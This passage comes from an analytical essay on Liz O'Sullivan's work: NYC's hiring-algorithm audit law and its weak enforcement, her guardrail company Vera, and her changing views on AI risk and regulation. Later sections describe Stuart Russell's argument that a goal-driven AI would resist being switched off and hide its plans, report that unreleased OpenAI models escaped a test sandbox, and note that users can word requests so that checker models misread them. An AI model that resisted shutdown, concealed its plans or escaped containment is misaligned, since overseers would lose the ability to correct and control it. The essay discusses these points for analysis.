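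The summary must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the employer reports what share of each group scored above the median. This can mislead when a company interviews only the top 5%, because two groups may score above the median equally often while one has almost nobody in the top 5%. Employers must also state how many people were left out of the calculation because their sex or race was unknown, and they may omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

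The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

Few employers have published audit reports or candidate notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, and the team found 18 audit reports and 13 candidate notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because they may not use such software or may have decided that their software falls outside the law's definition. Two companies using the same tool can have different duties if one gives its score more weight. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

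The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues report that some interviewees thought many or even most tools on the market fell below 0.8, and that several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

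Companies have a financial reason to keep quiet. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. O'Sullivan told Computer Weekly in 2022 that a company that uncovers a problem takes on extra liability. She thought this worry was fading, but the missing reports suggest that it was still strong a year later.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%, so this is less of a contradiction than it looks. Their more serious finding was that some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits.

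They calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *a* known applicants, and *x* more applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the earlier example, the tool selected 60 of the group's 200 known applicants. If another 50 applicants of unknown background all belonged to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate would be 60/250, or 24%, and its impact ratio would drop from 0.75 to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 110/250, or 44%, higher than the other group's 40%.

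On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* shows how much data can be missing from a large published audit. It reports a ratio of 0.96 for men, well above 0.8, based on 23.8 million assessments, but the calculation leaves out another 75 million records, about three-quarters of the total, because the candidate's gender was unknown.

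Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those audits did not test how the hiring tools treat people.

Pooling data across jobs can also hide problems. Suppose a tool picks 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5, but across both jobs the tool picks 75 of 200 people of each sex, for a perfect ratio of 1. O'Sullivan told Computer Weekly that averages over large numbers "can actually cover up harm". New York's guidance makes this worse. Its worked example appears to merge data across positions and even employers, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026).

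In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

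The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to commit to investigating all 17 fully. With a complaint line that loses most complaints, the lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement.)

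Federal pressure has weakened as well. In 2025, the government disbanded the AI and fairness programme at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces job-discrimination law, according to the State Bar of California's *Artificial Intelligence and Bias in Recruitment and Hiring* (2026). Job applicants can still sue, but they first have to find out that software harmed them.

### Who pays the auditor?

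Beamery chose Parity as its auditor and later chose a different one. An auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Local Law 144 bars an auditor from having a financial stake in the company or the result, but it still lets employers hire the auditor.

O'Sullivan argued that going easy on a client does not help it, because hidden problems grow and create greater risks later. She also said that auditors have an obligation to society not to soften their findings. Her argument works for a client that wants to fix its product, but one that only wants a certificate can look for a more lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that graded tools as having "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it gave a failing grade. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients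 may not have published the audits they failed.

Better rules could make audits more honest. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. New York does none of this for audits of hiring software, so their honesty depends heavily on the individual auditor.

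### Vera: rules between the user and the model

Vera, which O'Sullivan led with co-founder Justin Norman, sold software that sat between users and a generative AI model and applied a company's rules to both requests and responses. She told AlleyWatch that the software could block, redact or transform a request.

Suppose an insurance clerk pastes a customer's email into a chatbot and asks for a reply. The layer first scans the request for personal data, passwords, company secrets and attempts to trick the model. It finds the customer's name and policy number, removes them and sends the rest to the model. The model drafts a reply that promises a payout. The layer then checks the draft against the insurer's rules and withholds it from the clerk because one rule forbids promising money.

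A policy number is easy to find because it has a fixed format, but a trade secret or a cleverly worded trick is much harder to spot and may require another AI model. O'Sullivan wrote in *Goodbye, OpenAI* that Vera used OpenAI's models in its first version before switching to open-source ones. When she was at Parity, Aatresh and Hoffer had already asked her how one biased model could check another. She answered that Parity vetted its checking models for discriminatory bias. That vetting doesn't deal with users who deliberately look for wording the checker will misread, the same weakness she had pointed out in weapons.

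A filter that checks one answer at a time will also miss unfairness that appears only across many answers. The hiring tool with the impact ratio of 0.75 could pass every such check, because each rejection may look reasonable by itself.

Vera's customers wrote the rules, too. The product gave companies more control over their AI but gave no new information or right of appeal to people the AI had treated badly. Of the three businesses, Vera's had the least to do with accountability to outsiders.

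Vera raised $2.7 million in its first round, led by Differential Venture Partners, with Betaworks and Greycroft among the other investors, according to Vera's *Announcing*. Parsers VC, a database of start-ups, dates the round to 5 October 2023 and Vera's founding to 2021, the year O'Sullivan took over Parity. Parity may have become Vera, but the matching year is weak evidence. Parity was still using its own name in November 2022, and O'Sullivan's biography in Vera's *About Us* mentions Arthur but not Parity. Without a record of a merger or name change, it is safer to treat them as two companies that she ran in turn.

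It is also uncertain whether Vera still operates as of December 2026. The latest news in its Parsers VC listing is the 2 October 2024 launch of AI Gateway, a product for companies that want to expand their use of AI safely.

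## How did O'Sullivan's view of AI risk and regulation change?

In her 2019 ACLU essay, O'Sullivan told readers not to picture the Terminator. A machine like that would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. She described AGI as "basically, a sentient being" and did not expect it in her lifetime.

She thought machines much simpler than AGI could still do enormous damage. In UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI*, an interview from about 2020, she said it was no exaggeration to worry that autonomous weapons "could be part of an extinction event", or at least of ethnic cleansing. This fits her forecast about AGI, because governments could commit a massacre without it.

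In that interview, she put her hopes for regulation in cities and states. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, had restricted face recognition while bills in Congress stalled. She was most afraid of White House guidance that encouraged regulators to consider overriding local rules.

### Whose values?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A few weeks later, O'Sullivan and Scott Allen Cambo published *Whose “Human Values” Will AI Express?* on Vera's blog. They argued that besides bringing OpenAI publicity, the release was teaching it, through every question and angry post, how much bad behaviour people would put up with from a useful product. Testers had already drawn racist and sexist answers, confident falsehoods and help with committing crimes from ChatGPT. Cambo and O'Sullivan expected these risks to grow as AI improved, and thought only "ironclad moderation"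 could contain them.

But someone has to decide what moderation should block, and the public disagreed about what that should be. One Twitter user offered to "pay extra for a non-woke version" of ChatGPT. Edward Snowden called it censorship when the image generator Stable Diffusion dropped sexual content, a change the essay defends as a protection against images of child exploitation. Other cases were harder to decide, since a ban on insensitive remarks might make a model worse at writing fiction, and a model that can imitate people is useful to hackers as well as to everyone else. The two writers asked whether companies or the communities likely to be hurt most should settle such questions. They complained that OpenAI had settled them "dictatorially" and said it would probably put its customers' wishes first once people had to pay for ChatGPT.

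The complaint is fair, but the essay does not propose a way to decide. Asking the affected communities would not be enough, because their members disagree too. Vera's customer-written rules are one possible answer. They spread the decision among many companies but also give it to whoever is paying, which Cambo and O'Sullivan had warned about.

They also wrote as if the main difficulty were choosing the values. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, worry that developers cannot yet make a model reliably hold *any* chosen values.

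### The "near zero" essay

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Testers posted their strange conversations with it, newspapers discussed whether it was sentient, and a petition called for someone to "unplug the evil AI". O'Sullivan replied in *The Conversation About AI is Off the Rails* that the chatbot posed a "near zero risk of kinetic human annihilation".

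She reasoned that the chatbot multiplies matrices of numbers to predict the next word and has no malice or intent when it invents a source. She thought the fascination with its apparent moods was drawing attention away from problems that companies could still address, such as false answers in a search engine, the use of artists' work without their consent, and deepfake pornography. She wanted senators to ask Microsoft's chief executive whether taking Google's search revenue was worth the risk of disinformation. She also wanted companies to bring in experts before a release and regulators to use the powers they already had.

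O'Sullivan then gave her own list of AI's "existential risks": weapons accidents, propaganda, discrimination, labour exploitation, access to finance, unequal healthcare and automated surveillance. Researchers generally use "existential" more narrowly, for threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A war started by accident might do that, and so, less obviously, might surveillance that made a dictatorship impossible to remove. An unfair loan decision can wreck a person's life, but it does not threaten humanity. Using one word for all of these makes the neglected harms sound more urgent, but it also makes the risks harder to compare.

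Her claim about distraction is easier to test. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which already worried them more than catastrophe did. O'Sullivan could reply that senators and reporters have limited time, so the time they spend on catastrophe may still come at the expense of present harms. The experiments did not test that.

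### Does a dangerous machine need a mind?

In May 2023, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it called for treating that risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This doesn't conflict with O'Sullivan's estimate for Bing, a chatbot that could do little except search the web and write text, because the signatories were worried about later systems.

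The best reply to her essay is that a machine can be dangerous without malice or feelings. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. If the robot plans well enough, it will work out that it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't fear death. The same logic gives it reasons to gather resources and to hide its plans from anyone who might interfere, and a better planner will find more ways to do both. A system that only multiplies matrices could still be dangerous in this way, because its planning would consist of multiplying matrices.

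The argument depends on the machine pursuing its goal single-mindedly. A model that learned from human writing and was then trained to accept correction may not behave that way. People who fear losing control of AI and people who don't probably disagree mainly about how far such training can be trusted in very capable models.

O'Sullivan had already accepted part of the reply. In her ACLU essay, a software bug was enough to keep a drone from shutting down, and she never suggested that the drone would have to be sentient. She may not have applied the same reasoning to chatbots because they could do so little in early 2023.

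Companies have since turned these models into agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that unreleased models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, during a large evaluation with many agents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, described Anthropic's Mythos model as a wake-up call that could have "wreaked havoc on the internet" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Escaping a test environment is far less serious than causing extinction, but OpenAI did lose control of software that had no body and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings. O'Sullivan's reasons for dismissing the Bing chatbot would therefore not be good reasons for dismissing these systems.

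Her forecast about AGI also looks less likely now, at least on the usual definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to eWeek, Sam Altman told TIME that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that it would call AGI. Altman has an interest in saying so, but even if he is wrong by 20 years, AGI would arrive within the lifetime of somebody who graduated in 2012. O'Sullivan's own definition requires AGI to be sentient. Her forecast may still be right on that definition, but nobody could check it because there is no accepted test for sentience.

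### The advisory committee

Meanwhile, O'Sullivan was helping to write official advice as a member of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Congress had created the committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, with power only to advise. In April 2022, the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed its first 27 members, including O'Sullivan, then at Parity, for three-year terms. The others included people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, as well as academics, a trade-union technology director and heads of non-profits.

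Small working groups drafted NAIAC's documents. The full committee then discussed them in public and voted by roll call, and a majority was enough if a quorum was present. Members could approve a text, approve it with edits or recuse themselves. NAIAC (2023), the first-year report, warns that it does not necessarily represent every member's complete opinion.

That report set out 14 objectives and 24 actions. The committee wanted a chief responsible AI officer in the White House, a national research resource to widen access to computing power and data, and wider use of a guide to managing AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also wanted at least $4.45 million more for the Justice Department, which listed a single attorney under its programme for civil rights and AI. O'Sullivan served that year on the working groups for trustworthy AI and for research.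 Wider use of the NIST guide would have created more business for Vera and for Credo AI, another governance company whose chief executive was a committee member.

O'Sullivan wanted the committee's final report to go further. She and three other members published a separate statement, *Member Perspective* (2023). They had tried to base the committee's work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and they called the report's references to it "insufficient". They wanted the US to put civil and human rights above corporate concerns. They called for Congress to pass laws, starting with data privacy, and for public-interest audits with some way to remedy the harm they uncover. Vera's software offered no such remedy, so the statement did more than promote Vera's product.

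The statement is the clearest evidence of what O'Sullivan thought about regulation in this period. In 2020 she had looked to cities for regulation and feared federal interference, but by 2023 she was asking for federal law. The two positions are consistent, because she had feared weak federal rules that would override stronger local ones.

### Deciding how much risk is too much

The same four people then formed a working group on rights-respecting AI, co-chaired by O'Sullivan and Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society. Their proposal, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), addresses a gap in the NIST guide. Under the guide, an organisation should stop using an AI system whose risks are unacceptable, but it decides for itself which risks those are. The group argued that a government agency is not free to decide this however it likes, because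 the Constitution and civil-rights law already oblige it to protect people's rights.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't resolve the hard part, because two agencies could both accept it and still disagree about how many wrongful benefit refusals are too many. The proposal was released only as the working group's opinion, but that October the full committee issued a recommendation with the same title, according to the document list in NIST's *NAIAC* (2025).

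NAIAC also published a two-sentence statement that month, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), warning that arguments about existential risk should not detract from dealing with AI's existing risks or crowd out discussion of its benefits. The statement sounds a lot like O'Sullivan's Bing essay, but it is a collective text, and the resemblance does not prove that she wrote it or voted for it. But NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), also from October, passed on experts' proposals for "kill switches" and for classified research on accidental loss of control. In *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, reminded the committee that its legal duties included advising on progress toward AGI.

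O'Sullivan's own remarks appear in the minutes of NAIAC's meeting on 22 February 2024. The committee was considering how much federal police agencies should disclose about their AI. She asked whether the agencies' published lists of AI systems should be audited regularly, and colleagues suggested extending the audits to all federal agencies. She got three items on handling data added to the policies agencies would have to write. She also asked whether prosecutors should tell defendants when AI had helped build the case against them, and the subcommittee replied that it might take that up later. When the discussion turned to AI's benefits, she said the priority given to safety should depend on the risk posed by each use of AI.

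Three months later she was one of six listed contributors to NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024). The committee defined safety broadly enough to include both biased software and biological weapons, and it called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative". Because only six people contributed, the text probably reflects O'Sullivan's view more closely than the 2023 statement does, though it is still a joint work. It gives more weight to catastrophic risks than her Bing essay did.

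The committee also endorsed the idea that an AI system's safety depends largely on where and how people use it. That is true of a hiring tool, but less true of the models that escaped OpenAI's sandbox before the company had released them to anyone.

### What became of the advice

Part of the working group's idea reached federal policy in March 2024, when the White House budget office told agencies to stop using AI that affected people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards. The committee may have had little to do with this, since many others were pressing for the same thing. The Trump administration replaced the rules in April 2025, keeping a duty to stop using high-impact systems that fail to comply but dropping most of the specific requirements on discrimination.

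NAIAC adapted quickly to the new president, approving a draft report on 28 January 2025 with ten focus areas for the Trump administration. *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists US competitiveness and innovation as the first of the report's cross-cutting priorities. In 2023, O'Sullivan and her three colleagues had asked for nearly the reverse order of priorities. NIST's list of the committee's earlier work now links to copies in the Internet Archive.

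The first members' terms were due to end in spring 2025. It is unclear whether O'Sullivan received a second term, or how active the committee has been since the January vote. In May 2026, the White House was considering a working group that could oversee testing of powerful models before deployment, according to press reports cited by Hardin. O'Sullivan had also asked for expert checks before release, but she was thinking of disinformation and civil rights, while the White House was concerned about cyberattacks and national security.

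### Selling the brakes

Sometime between late 2023 and September 2024, O'Sullivan published Vera's *A Letter From Our CEO*. She wrote that working within the government had changed her, and that she had come to think it was "far too easy to criticize AI from afar" and much harder to build it. She now looked forward to a "beneficial, accelerated AI future". In the letter she only summarized this change, without explaining what in her government work had changed her mind. She gave the full story in an essay on her personal blog.

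She opened with a joke by the racing driver Mario Andretti about drivers who think brakes are for slowing the car down. The point is that good brakes let a driver go faster. She also compared Vera to a gummy vitamin, which people take because it tastes like candy. She argued that companies will not adopt safeguards that are slow, expensive or manual, however good the science behind them, so a seller should combine safeguards with something companies already want.

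In Vera's case that was model routing, which sends each request to a suitable model instead of using the most expensive one for everything. In a made-up example, a company sends 10,000 requests a day to a model that costs 2 cents per request, or $200 a day. A router sends the 7,000 easy requests to a model that costs 0.2 cents each, which cuts the daily bill to $74 ($14 for the easy requests and $60 for the rest). Checking every request against the company's rules might cost another 0.1 cents each, or $10, bringing the total to $84, so the company still saves $116 a day with the added safeguards.

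The weakness is that all the savings come from the router. A rival could sell routing without the checks, and the customer would save $126. Customers will therefore buy the two together only if they want the checks anyway or the law requires them. Companies want to protect their own secrets, but they have less reason to pay for checks that protect a rejected job applicant. The commercial argument for those checks still depends on the regulation that O'Sullivan asked for in 2023.

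O'Sullivan seems to have changed mostly her method, although the letter reads like a conversion. She was already optimistic in the UNC Alumni interview, soon after she co-founded Arthur, when she said that she still very much believed in the power of AI and that it needed "limits and controls". She also still supported public rules around the time she wrote the letter, pressing in February 2024 for audits and for disclosure to defendants.

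Her priorities may also have shifted a little. The 2023 statement put rights above corporate concerns, while the letter offers companies lower bills and faster progress and never mentions legislation or the people AI systems judge. Those omissions are weak evidence, since it is a sales letter. But O'Sullivan had accused OpenAI of acting dictatorially, and when Vera stopped using its models, she wrote that the reason had "nothing to do with ethics".

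Her latest known statements on these subjects date from 2024. As far as is known, she has not said publicly whether the events of 2025 and 2026 have changed her mind about AGI or losing control of AI.
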